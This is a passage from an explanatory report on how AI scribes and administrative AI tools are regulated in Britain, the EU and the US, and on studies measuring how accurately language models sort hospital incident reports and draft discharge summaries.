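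Leaving out a fact doesn't change the product's status. Software that omits Mrs Harker's penicillin allergy has not derived or recommended anything new, so it still fits Example 5. The test therefore covers only unwanted additions, although NHS England's guidance includes missing critical information among the hazards of scribes. The joint letter also lists creating discharge summaries, alongside ordering medicines and tests, as one of the "more advanced actions" that scribes are likely to support in future.

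The products in Examples 2 and 7 have the same function: they summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. But the product in Example 7 is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A claim to support diagnosis can also amount to "direct diagnosis", so a maker who advertised a product this way might need independent certification for Class IIa. The MHRA does not state a class for Example 7.

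There is a reasonable case for regulating the same software differently depending on what its maker claims. A doctor who has read that a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more than one who thinks of it as a typed-up note. The rule also stops makers from advertising medical benefits they have never had to demonstrate. But the software would make the same errors with or without the claim.

In Example 6, the maker describes the product as a summarising tool and adds a disclaimer, but promotes a feature that suggests diagnoses and treatments. The MHRA gives more weight to the feature. In Example 9, the software suggests diagnoses with little or no explanation, so the clinician has to rely on the output instead of their own knowledge. The fourth American condition addresses the same problem.

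Unlike the administrative products, the product in Example 8 saves its notes without a clinician's review and orders tests on its own. The MHRA doesn't say whether the missing review alone would make it a medical device. Bristows thinks it probably would, because software that writes directly into a patient's record is hard to describe as merely helping a clinician with paperwork.

Products can move between these examples as they develop. An update could turn a scribe like the one in Example 2 into Example 6 after a hospital has bought it. The MHRA expects makers to reconsider a product's status with every change, and the joint letter tells NHS organisations to have a process for reviewing new functions.

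### The Royal College of Physicians' objection

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the decision. It calls scribes "inference machines" and argues that they do more than record speech, because they judge what the speech means and what is important enough to include in a summary. The College thinks the software provides decision support "in all but name" when a doctor uses such a summary to choose a treatment.

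The MHRA's guidance implies that a document can be useful in clinical decisions without having a medical purpose, and the clinician remains responsible for the decision. If usefulness were enough to make something a medical device, a word processor or a digitised textbook might be one too.

That comparison works less well for summarising tools than for software that reproduces a whole textbook, because summarising means selecting from the patient's history, which takes some clinical judgement. The MHRA may still be reading the law correctly, since the 2002 regulations depend on the maker's intended purpose and were not written with this kind of software in mind.

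The College also objects that similar products may face different rules because of their marketing. Examples 2 and 7 support this objection. The College expects individual clinicians and NHS trusts (which run hospitals) to bear more of the responsibility for errors, instead of sharing it with makers under device law. The joint letter leaves review to users, but contracts can still give suppliers some of the responsibility, as NHS England recommends.

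BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of AI scribes. Experts also worry about "lossy compression", in which a scribe discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing the rest. If the scribe discards a quiet "not", the clinician cannot recover it from the transcript.

The College's other arguments are less convincing. It warns that the decision could leave the NHS with a fragmented set of tools that do not connect to patient records. Device status has little to do with that, and the joint letter tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to their electronic records, whether or not the scribes are medical devices. The College also warns that a failure now could lead to harsher rules later, which is plausible but hard to test.

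The previous policy would not have given the College much either. Most summarising scribes would presumably have been Class I, so their makers would have assessed their own products. The College mainly lost the duties makers have after a sale, especially incident reporting. It has asked for continued oversight, with proper evaluation of benefits and systems to detect harm. That request is aimed at much the same gap and would not strictly require scribes to be classed as medical devices.

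The technology trade association techUK asked the MHRA to clarify how it classifies low-risk AI and warned of "over-classification of AI as 'medical device'".

### The National Commission and the government's response

The National Commission published its final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), six weeks after the scribe decision. The doctors who chaired the commission wrote in the foreword that health professionals would welcome AI's help with routine and frustrating tasks. But most of the report's main recommendations concern products that are already medical devices. These include supervised early use of new models, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, none of which would apply to a tool like the one in Example 5.

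According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants to update the definition of a medical device to make it clearer when the law covers software and AI. This is the recommendation most likely to affect administrative tools. A new definition could confirm the July position or bring some summarising tools back under device law.

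The Commission also criticised Class I because manufacturers have placed many AI products there by self-declaration, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. Some of these products may need more oversight before use, so making every scribe a Class I device may not have solved the problem. In the Commission's earlier research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

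A few of the Commission's recommendations could apply to software whether or not it is a medical device. The Commission wants hospitals, professionals, regulators and makers to share responsibility for AI, with contracts that set out each side's duties, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use. It also wants the health department to work with other organisations to ensure that patients can get redress for poor care as AI spreads. Both would matter to a patient whose summary omitted an allergy.

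The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, sets out the government's first steps on all the recommendations. The main commitment for administrative tools is a consultation in 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA will consult on how AI products qualify as devices and which class they belong in. The nine examples may therefore soon change.

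The MHRA also promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI medical devices. Administrative products change just as quickly as these devices, but the guidance will cover them only if an update makes them medical devices.

### The European Union

EU classification also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but it puts more software in the higher classes. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation, medical device software is in Class IIa or above if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in Class IIa or IIb, and all other medical device software is in Class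 I.

Rule 11 applies only to software that already counts as a device, so it does not determine whether a scribe is a device. If a summarising tool were a device, Class I might be hard to defend, because GPs use discharge summaries to make treatment decisions. In a higher class, the tool would need certification from an outside body. The two likely outcomes in the EU, falling outside the device rules or needing outside certification, are therefore further apart than the two in Britain.

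According to Bristows, the EU has not published definitive guidance on scribes. There are long-standing rumours that a committee on borderline products is considering a case that the Norwegian regulator referred to it. The EU's position also matters within the UK, because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. The MHRA's July guidance does not apply there, so a hospital in Belfast cannot rely on its Example 5.

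The EU's AI Act adds a second test. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain existing laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. An AI device in Class IIa would normally meet this test, but most Class I software and scribes that are not devices would not.

The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses. It includes emergency patient triage, but not clinical notes, discharge summaries or incident reports.

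High-risk systems have to meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As of December 2026, these requirements did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Where incident-report sorting falls

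Software that sorts incident reports is probably not a medical device under any of these laws, though none of them mentions it.

In the United States, a tool that counts falls or separates medication errors from other events resembles the "business analytics" or "information about patient populations" covered by the administrative exclusion. In Great Britain, the tool's purpose is relevant, since it helps managers learn from past events and does not diagnose or treat anyone. The MHRA's examples concern voice products, but the definition of a medical device is the same for all software. EU guidance on medical software reserves device status for software that acts for the benefit of individual patients, which seems to exclude a tool that looks for patterns across thousands of reports. Sorting reports is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

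The software could become a medical device if it went beyond sorting reports and recommended care for a particular patient. Suppose it read the report of Mrs Harker's double dose of morphine as soon as the nurse filed it, and advised the ward to monitor her breathing. If a British maker intended the software to give that advice, it would probably be a medical device.

### Whether non-device status means lower risk

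The MHRA's guidance excludes products that are not medical devices from its scope and does not give them a risk rating. It advises users to consider carefully what they need to know and do to use these products safely. People easily treat the legal category as a safety rating. National Health Executive, a trade publication, described the MHRA's decision as removing uncertainty for organisations that wanted to introduce "lower-risk AI tools".

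The administrative category is partly related to risk. The MHRA's five administrative examples all restate existing information for a clinician to review, which are two of the usual reasons for expecting less harm. But the MHRA relies on the maker's description of the product for both. A scribe that omitted one allergy in ten would have the same regulatory status as one that omitted one in a thousand, and a hospital could use either even if its doctors approved every draft unread.

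American law allows for the possibility that software excluded from device law is dangerous. The health secretary can bring excluded decision support software back under that law after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The label "not a medical device" is best read as meaning that medical device law doesn't cover the software. It also makes the software's risk harder to measure, because the maker has no duty to tell the MHRA when the product contributes to serious harm. Evidence on whether administrative tools are lower risk therefore has to come mostly from researchers and from the hospitals and practices that use them.

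## Sorting incident reports by type

Sorting incident reports ought to be the safest of the administrative uses. The software only picks a label from a list, and the patient has often gone home by the time anyone acts on it. Sorting is also the easiest use to test, because researchers can compare each label with an expert's.

### Why hospitals sort reports

Hospitals receive far more incident reports than they can investigate. Fong, Adams and colleagues write in *Does one size fit all?* (2024) that many US facilities have tens of thousands of reports to analyse, and that safety analysts review them by hand. Sorting helps a hospital choose which reports to investigate. It also reveals patterns that no single ward can see. If ten wards each report one mix-up between milligrams and millilitres of liquid morphine, each ward thinks its error was isolated. A pharmacist who finds all ten reports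 under the same heading has a reason to change how the hospital supplies the drug.

Sorting incident reports by type only works if staff use the same categories. Staff at Västerås Hospital in Sweden did not, according to Lindner (2024) in *Development of a hospital pharmacist led re-evaluation of medication errors*. The reporting system lacked suitable terms for medication errors and there were no agreed guidelines, so a single type of error could end up in several categories. Nobody combined the departments' reports either, which made it hard to plan prevention. The hospital's pharmacists began reclassifying the reports themselves, which Lindner and Halvarsson describe as a pilot study in *Hospital pharmacist-led re-evaluation of medication errors*. Reclassifying improved the labels, but Krifors and colleagues point out that it takes too much of the pharmacists' time to use on a large scale.

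Training more people did not solve the problem. About 400 staff in the surrounding region, Västmanland, have learned to register these incidents, yet AI Sweden reports that they still do it in very different ways and that up to 30% of medication incidents are missed. Wong and colleagues cite an analysis of about 2,900 American reports that also found major inconsistencies.

Even perfect sorting would cover only a small part of what goes wrong. Incident reporting systems capture around 1% of medication errors, according to research that Krifors and colleagues cite. They also cite observational studies that found errors in 11.7% to 13.2% of hospital doses. Västmanland gives about 2.7 million doses a year, so the lower rate would mean more than 300,000 errors, while staff record roughly 700. The comparison is crude, and most of those errors presumably do little harm, but it shows that a count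 of reports depends heavily on what staff decide to report. One alternative is to look for incidents in the medical records themselves, which Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to do in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*.

### The Västmanland study

Krifors and colleagues wanted a language model to reclassify incident reports in place of pharmacists. They had 75,000 anonymised reports from 2019 to 2024, which more than 500 people had classified. Pharmacists had reclassified 2,434 of them as either unrelated to medication or one of eight kinds of medication error, settling disagreements by discussion. The researchers used these reports to write the prompt. They did not retrain the model, so a hospital could use the same prompt with a newer one.

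The first prompts did not work well:

- A prompt with examples of correct and incorrect classifications matched the manual labels only about 50% of the time. The researchers blame the examples, which were inconsistent because so many people had labelled them.
- A prompt with explicit rules, taken from the hospital's guidelines and from patterns in the data, reached about 75%. A simpler version that relied on the model's own knowledge reached 67%.
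- A prompt that added the pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb also reached about 75%. In several of the remaining disagreements, the model had arguably followed the guidelines better than the person had.

The researchers then added a critic, a second prompt for the model to review each classification and give reasons. Whenever this review conflicted with the first answer, pharmacists looked at the report and the researchers revised the main prompt. At this stage, the critic was mainly used to find gaps in the written rules.

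For the final test, two hospital pharmacists independently classified 200 new reports from January to March 2024. The model's answer matched their consensus on whether a report was medication-related in 192 cases, or 96% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 98.3%). This result may not be comparable with the earlier 75%, because it is unclear from the paper whether the earlier figures refer to this yes-or-no question or to the eight categories. Some of the improvement may also have come from comparing the model with more careful labels.

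In five of the eight disagreements, the model classified a report as medication-related and the pharmacists did not. The other three were the reverse. The model clearly misread two of the eight reports, once by not counting chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, as a medication and once by mistaking the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. In two more, it applied the rules in the prompt too strictly and overlooked organisational or communication problems that the pharmacists thought relevant. Another report involved a technical fault that could have affected a patient's medication later, and either answer was reasonable. The remaining three were ambiguous.

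Choosing among the eight kinds of medication error was much harder. The model matched the pharmacists on 153 of the 200 reports, or 76.5%.

Krifors and colleagues conclude that the model can match or surpass human experts, but their test could not show that it surpasses them, because they defined the correct answer as the experts' consensus. It is more useful to compare the model with the staff who normally label the reports, and it probably does well by that comparison. If AI Sweden's figure of up to 30% refers to reports filed under the wrong heading, even a model that missed a tenth of medication errors would be an improvement.

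### Voting on each label

A language model's answer can change from one run to the next, so each report gets six labels. Each of three runs of the classifying prompt produces one label, and a critic's review after each run produces another. Krifors and colleagues define reliability as the share of the six labels that agree.

| Split of the six labels | Reliability | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
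| 6–0 | 100% | Accept the label |
| 5–1 | 83% | Accept the label |
| 4–2 | 67% | Send to a person |
| 3–3 | 50% | Send to a person |

Voting works very well against random mistakes. If each of the six labels had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, at least five would be wrong in only about one report in 600.

The labels are not independent, though, because they all come from the same model reading the same report under the same rules. A model that doesn't count chlorhexidine as a medication will probably make that mistake all six times, and the measured reliability will then be 100%. Although a split vote is a good sign that a report is ambiguous, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

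The paper does not give the votes for the eight disagreements, so it is unclear how many of them a person would have seen. It also doesn't give the share of reports with a 4–2 or 3–3 split, which a hospital would need to work out how many reports its pharmacists would still have to read.

### From 200 test reports to a year's worth

The 96% figure is a poor guide to how many of the model's flags would be correct in everyday use. That depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity, and calculating those requires knowing how many of the 200 test reports were really medication errors. The paper does not report that number.

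Assume for the moment that it was even, with 100 medication errors and 100 other reports. The model missed three medication errors, so its sensitivity was 97%. It wrongly flagged five other reports, so its specificity was 95%. If medication errors make up 5.5% of Västmanland's 13,000 or so reports a year, that is 715 medication errors and 12,285 other reports:

- true flags: 97% of 715, or about 694
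- missed medication errors: the remaining 21
- false flags: 5% of 12,285, or about 614
- positive predictive value: 694 ÷ (694 + 614), or about 53%

Nearly half the flagged reports would therefore have nothing to do with medication, even though the model agreed with the experts 96% of the time in the test.

The even split is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The paper's methods section calls the 200 "medication error reports", which could mean that staff had already labelled them that way and that most were medication errors. If the researchers instead drew them at random from all incidents, only about 11 would have been medication errors.

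| Medication errors among the 200 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags a year | False flags a year | Missed a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 73% | 97% | 520 | 325 | 195 | 62% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 694 | 614 | 21 | 53% |
| 180 | 98% | 75% | 703 | 3,071 | 12 | 19% |

All three rows are consistent with the published result of five disagreements in one direction and three in the other. In the first row, the model misses more than a quarter of medication errors, while in the last it sends pharmacists a large number of false alarms.

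The small sample adds more uncertainty. Even with an equal split, 95 correct answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true specificity of about 89% to 98%. There could then be about 200 to 1,400 false flags a year, and the positive predictive value could range from about a third to more than three quarters.

The subcategory result also looks worse given the even split, because the 76.5% covers all 200 reports. If the 153 matches include the 95 reports that the model correctly identified as unrelated to medication, the model chose the right subcategory for only 58 of the 100 real medication errors.

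The same software would have a higher positive predictive value in a hospital where medication errors make up more of the reports. In the mid-Atlantic US health system that Fong and colleagues studied, medication and fluid events accounted for 17% of reports, so a classifier with 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 80%. A hospital therefore can't rely on a positive predictive value measured elsewhere, even if the software and the prompt are identical.

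A positive predictive value of 53% is tolerable if a person checks the flags. Under the even split, a pharmacist would read about 1,300 reports instead of 13,000 and find all but 21 of the medication errors. The low value is a much bigger problem if the hospital accepts every label with at least five votes, because many of the false flags could enter its statistics unchecked.

### False alarms in an obstetric study

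In *Accuracy of a Proprietary Large Language Model in Labeling Obstetric Incident Reports*, Johnson, Brown and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label 370 real reports from maternity units by topic, such as neonatal resuscitation supplies and lactation support. They used a clinician's labels as the reference.

The model applied 79 labels where the clinician had applied 49. Of the model's labels, 42 were correct and 37 were false, giving a positive predictive value of 53.2%. It missed seven of the clinician's labels, so its sensitivity was 85.7%. Its specificity was still 97.9% because each label applied to very few reports, and most of the model's decisions were therefore easy cases where the label didn't apply.

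Some of those 37 labels may have been reasonable. The clinician approved of the model's justification for 60.8% of the labels, which would be 48 of the 79. Only 42 matched the clinician's own labels, so the clinician apparently accepted the justification for at least a few labels they had not applied. With only one clinician as the reference, it's hard to tell the model's mistakes from the clinician's oversights.

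### Ranking reports by severity

A hospital can also have the software rank reports by likely severity instead of giving each one a yes-or-no label. Safety specialists then start at the top and read as many as they have time for. Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, tried this with 101,239 reports from a large Canadian health system. Only 1,037, about 1%, described severe events, meaning substantial harm such as a death or a life-threatening outcome.

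The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model, to give each report a priority score. They tested it on a fifth of the reports, which would be about 20,000 reports with some 200 severe events. The 200 reports the model ranked highest contained 77% of the severe events. Ranking the same reports by the severity staff entered when filing them put only 21% of the severe events in the top 200. A version trained on older reports and tested on newer ones did about as well.

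This is probably the best evidence that a language model can help with incident reports, because the test kept severe events as rare as they are in practice. But the comparison slightly favors the model. Staff rate events soon after they happen, before anyone has investigated them, and research cited by Chen and colleagues has found that the ratings vary with a person's role and familiarity with the scale. In practice, trained specialists also screen the reports, and the study did not compare the model with them.

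A committee had reviewed only the 2,675 reports that specialists escalated, and the researchers assumed that none of the rest was severe. If a specialist had wrongly passed over a severe event, the model's score would have dropped for finding it. The study therefore shows that the model can reproduce the hospital's judgement, but not whether it would catch severe events that the hospital overlooks. About a quarter of the known severe events were outside the top 200, so a specialist who stopped reading there would have missed them.

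*Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, 2025) reports a similar result from radiotherapy, where models detected severe incidents about as well as people did. The test used a curated dataset, so it is weaker evidence of how models perform when severe events are rare.

### Falls in an Italian health authority

Falls are usually obvious, unlike medication errors, which are hard to define. The useful details are where the fall happened and whether it hurt the patient, and these are often recorded only in the report's free text. *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text* (Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to extract these details from Italian reports. Two clinicians coded the same reports by hand, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

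For location, the researchers had 187 records. The best accuracy for identifying falls in a patient's room was 94.7%, or about ten errors, compared with 67% for answering "hospital room" every time. For injury, they had 93 records, and the best accuracy was 97.8%. The model missed two of the 64 injuries and had no false positives.

In one of the errors, a report mentioned the bathroom but said staff had found the patient near the bed. A person would infer that the fall happened in the bedroom, but the model got it wrong, probably because the word "bathroom" was in the text.

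These are good results on an easier task than a hospital would face. Rango and colleagues included only records that stated where the patient fell or whether there was an injury. Real reports often omit these details, which may be why the researchers had only half as many records for injury as for location. If a nurse writes "patient found on floor at 3 a.m.", the correct answer to both questions is "not stated". The researchers did not test whether the model could recognise when this information was missing.

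The researchers also chose the model's settings on the same records they used to measure its accuracy, so a fresh set of reports would have given a fairer estimate. They tried several values for temperature, which controls how random the output is, and for a penalty on repeated words. The best temperatures were 0.7 for location and 1.2 for injury. There is no obvious reason why identifying an injury should need more randomness, so the difference may be mostly luck. Reusing the records probably had little effect on the results, since none of the reported accuracy, sensitivity or specificity figures fell below 91.3% for location or 95.3% for injury under any combination of settings.

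The injury label is also broad. Mrs Harker's bruised hip and a broken one would both count as "yes", but a hospital deciding which falls to investigate needs to tell them apart. Rango and colleagues warn against assuming the model could grade severity, because their records had too little detail to test this.

### Smaller models

Sorting incident reports by type doesn't seem to need a large chatbot. In *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025), Wang and Magrabi used BERT, a much smaller kind of language model that developers can train to assign labels. They trained it on 2,860 Australian reports covering ten types of incident, then tested it on three other sets, one of which had 6,000 reports from a separate hospital-level system.

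The researchers measured performance with the F-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are. This makes it more informative than concordance when some types are rare. BERT scored above 89% on every test set, compared with 81% for an older kind of neural network. It also did better on rare types, such as problems with clinical handover. On the medium and low severity levels, which the researchers call ambiguous, it improved on the older network by 3.6% to 19.7%.

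The earlier classifiers described in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (2017) used the words in a report but not how they fitted together. One labelled a report about a deteriorating patient as a medication problem because it included a long list of drugs. Others rated incidents as extremely severe because of phrases such as "incorrect patient" or "police notified", even when nobody had been harmed.

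A hospital can run a small model on its own computers, so the reports never have to leave the building. Using a chatbot instead may save less labelling than critics of small models usually suggest. They argue that a small model needs thousands of labelled examples while a chatbot needs only a prompt, but Krifors and colleagues had 2,434 expert-labelled reports to help them write their prompt.

### From labelling to explaining

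Hospitals ultimately want to know why incidents happen, but language models are noticeably worse at identifying causes than at sorting reports by type. The clearest evidence comes from projects that gave the same model both easier and harder tasks.

Staff at Stanford Medicine Children's Health in California used GPT-4o to analyse their weekly safety reports. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025), the model assigned problems to broad categories with 91% accuracy and to subcategories with 83%.

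In another study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula (2025) ran Gemma 2, a small open model, on 10,063 reports from Switzerland's national database. They used an ordinary laptop to find out what a hospital without special hardware could do. For each report, the model had to identify the event, its main cause and any contributing factors that made the incident more likely or more serious. One researcher then checked 100 of the results by hand, and the other checked 20 of those.

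| Study | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Krifors and colleagues | Medication-related or not: 96% | Kind of medication error: 76.5% |
| Children's Hospital Association | Broad category: 91% | Subcategory: 83% |
| Denecke and Paula | Event: 92% | Cause: 84%; contributing factors: 72% |

The Swiss figure for events is 90% in the paper's detailed results, which doesn't change the pattern. Part of the drop in the first two rows occurs because there are more wrong answers to choose from. The Swiss model had no fixed list for any of its three tasks, and its results seem to differ because the text contains more of the answer for some tasks than for others. A nurse nearly always writes down what happened but may not know why.

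The model reported contributing factors for nine of the 100 incidents where the text described none, and it got the factors wrong for another 17. In one report, a patient had received the wrong oxycodone product. The model listed the lack of a double-checking system as a contributing factor, although the report did not mention double-checking. The guess was plausible and may have been true of that ward, but the model had been prompted to use only information from the text.

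In another Swiss case, a patient with poor kidney function received a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, then developed kidney failure. The model recorded the kidney failure as the event. For a safety team, the event was giving the patient that drug, since that is what the hospital could have prevented.

Other researchers have also had modest results when using models to explain incidents. Wang and colleagues tested four small models on 300 reports of completed investigations, in which experts had labelled 1,338 contributing factors. The best model, again BERT, had an F-score of 63.6%. *Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 573 reports of incidents involving electronic records. The best ones correctly extracted only somewhat more than half of the risk factors.

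All these models were well behind the best available by the end of 2026. Newer ones would probably make fewer reading mistakes, but they still couldn't recover a cause that nobody wrote down. Administrative software is expected to be safe mainly because it restates the record, and a model that fills in a missing cause is no longer doing that. Some researchers go further and ask models to propose root causes and remedies, as in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026).

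### What a misfiled report can cause

How much a wrong label matters depends largely on whether the errors are random. Suppose staff file ten reports of liquid morphine mix-ups, and the software puts two or three under the wrong heading. A pharmacist would still see seven or eight and probably still act.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. Suppose nurses on several wards mistake chlorhexidine for another clear liquid. If the software never classifies chlorhexidine as a medication, it will file all their reports under other categories. A pharmacist who searches the medication errors will find none of these reports and have no sign that any are missing.

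False flags distort the totals as well. Under the even-split assumption, the software would flag about 1,308 reports a year in Västmanland, when the true number of reported medication errors is 715. If the hospital then introduced a safety measure that halved those errors, the number of flags would fall to about 961, a drop of about 27% instead of 50%, because the 614 false flags would remain. An analyst could correct for this, but only if someone had measured the software's sensitivity and specificity locally.

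A wrong explanation of an incident could lead a hospital to fix the wrong thing. The best model Wang and colleagues tested often mislabelled organisational factors as personal ones. If a nurse gives a wrong dose because the ward is two nurses short, and the software attributes the error to the nurse, the hospital may retrain the nurse and leave the staffing unchanged.

The main risk with severe events is delay. Chen and colleagues note that finding these events late can hold up the investigation and any follow-up. None of these studies traced a misfiled report to see whether it contributed to another incident, so the size of the risk is unknown.

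### Whether sorting saves time or prevents incidents

None of these studies measured whether sorting reports with a language model led to fewer incidents. Krifors and colleagues suggest that future research examine, among other things, whether the software measurably improves patient safety and how well it fits into everyday work.

There is slightly more evidence on staff time. The team at Stanford Children's spent around 100 hours developing its system and another 85 validating it. The Children's Hospital Association says the system freed substantially more time every week, but doesn't give a figure. If it saved five hours a week, it would take about nine months to save as much time as the team had spent on it, not counting maintenance. The model also identified two or three times as many problems as the manual summaries had, which could be very useful, though someone then has to deal with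 them.

A hospital in Singapore used a language model earlier in the process, to help supervisors write investigation reports on falls and medication incidents. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 reports written using the tool with 75 older ones. The new reports were more complete, averaging 13.6 on a checklist, against 11.8 for the older ones. The supervisors had chosen to use the tool, so they may have been more careful writers anyway. The tool also marked missing information for them to fill in, which may have helped as much as the drafting did. The researchers state that their results do not demonstrate any effect on patient safety.

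Counting reports would make it difficult to show that sorting software reduces errors. Staff who see that someone reads their reports may file more of them, so a successful system could make a hospital look more dangerous. Only around 1% of medication errors are reported, so the number of reports could double without any change in the number of errors. Researchers would need an independent measure, such as watching nurses give out medicines before and after the hospital introduced the software.

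## Drafting discharge summaries for other clinicians

Discharge summaries are a harder test of the claim that administrative uses carry less risk, because a faulty summary can lead the doctor who receives it to change a patient's prescription the same day. A misfiled incident report, by comparison, mostly distorts a hospital's totals. Several research teams have compared software-drafted summaries with ones that doctors wrote, and their results conflict.

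### What the next doctor needs

Mrs Harker's GP needs to know what was wrong with her, which medicines have changed and why, which test results are still to come, and what the hospital wants the practice to do. If the summary gives only "amlodipine stopped", the GP may restart the drug when her blood pressure is next high, but probably won't if it also explains that the drug was stopped because she got dizzy and fell.

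Pending tests are easy to overlook. If the laboratory was still culturing Mrs Harker's sputum when she went home, the record contains a request but no result. The GP needs to be able to learn from the summary that a result is coming and who will act on it.

A missing summary may also do harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* cites research in which patients without one had a 79% higher rate of readmission within a week and a 37% higher rate within 28 days. This association doesn't show that missing summaries cause readmissions, since a ward too busy to write them may also send patients home too early.

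In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), April Liang, a hospital doctor at Stanford, estimates that a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, depending on how complicated the case is.

### Turning a long record into a short summary

About 80% of an electronic record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The paper describes a system that researchers built at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The system uses structured template prompts to produce two sections, a clinical summary and a list of plans and requested actions.

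A simpler method is to put every note into one prompt in date order. The record supplier Epic makes a tool that does this, and University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands tested it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, GPT-4o, received basic patient details, the main problem, a list of other problems, and the clinical notes with their authors and dates. The prompt told it to concentrate on clinically relevant events, leave out routine ones and infer nothing beyond the notes. The model got test results, scans and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in a note. If Mrs Harker had a low sodium level and no one wrote about it, the draft could not include it.

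Stanford's system, MedAgentBrief, works in stages, which *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* sets out:

1. The model drafts a summary from the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. It goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds anything important and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
3. It checks the summary for claims that the notes don't support, and the software turns the tags into citations.

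A doctor who doubts that anyone stopped Mrs Harker's amlodipine can follow the citation in the summary and check the note. Citations don't help the doctor notice that the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, because an omitted statement has no citation.

Timing causes omissions too. Stanford's software produced its drafts at midnight, so if doctors stopped the amlodipine on the morning Mrs Harker went home, the draft would still list it as a current medicine. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes three reasons why items were missing from Stanford's drafts. Some events happened after the software had run, some laboratory and pathology data were stored outside the notes, and the model failed to identify some important details. A better model would help mainly with the third. The hospital would have to fix the first two by running the software later and giving it more of the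 record.

### One hundred admissions in San Francisco

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, tested GPT-4 against hospital doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. They randomly chose 100 admissions from 2019 to 2022 that had lasted three to six days. The model wrote the narrative part of each summary from the daily progress notes, according to Practical Reviews' *Potential for LLMs to Aid Clinicians by Drafting Discharge Summary Narratives*. Twenty-two senior doctors then reviewed the model's version and the doctor's original without knowing which was which, with two reviewers for each text.

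The reviewers scored the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, from 0 to 7. A score of 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 extra treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death.

| Average result | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
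| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm score of a single error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm score of a whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality between the model's summaries and the doctors' was small enough to be due to chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference.

The model made more errors than the doctors, about 291 compared with 182 across 100 summaries, though its typical error was no more harmful. When the reviewers scored each summary as a whole for potential harm, the model's average was more than double the doctors', but both were low. Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse were rare. The model made six and the doctors made five, too few to show a difference between them.

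Williams and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), explain that the model's extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies. Its higher scores for concision and lower scores for comprehensiveness probably have the same cause.

Hallucinations were just as likely in the doctors' summaries. The researchers suggest that a doctor may have learned something by the time of writing that nobody had put in the notes. If a patient mentions on her way out that her daughter is coming to stay, and her doctor adds this to the summary, a reviewer who has only the notes would count a true statement as a hallucination. Doctors also misremember things, so some of the hallucinations were presumably real errors.

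### One hundred emergency visits

The emergency department study comes from the same university and has the same lead author, but GPT-4's task was easier. For each of 100 patients, it condensed a single note of about 800 words into a summary of about 235 words. Two trainee emergency doctors checked every summary against the original note.

Only 33% of GPT-4's discharge summaries were free of errors, and only 10% of the older GPT-3.5's were. Among GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% contained omissions.

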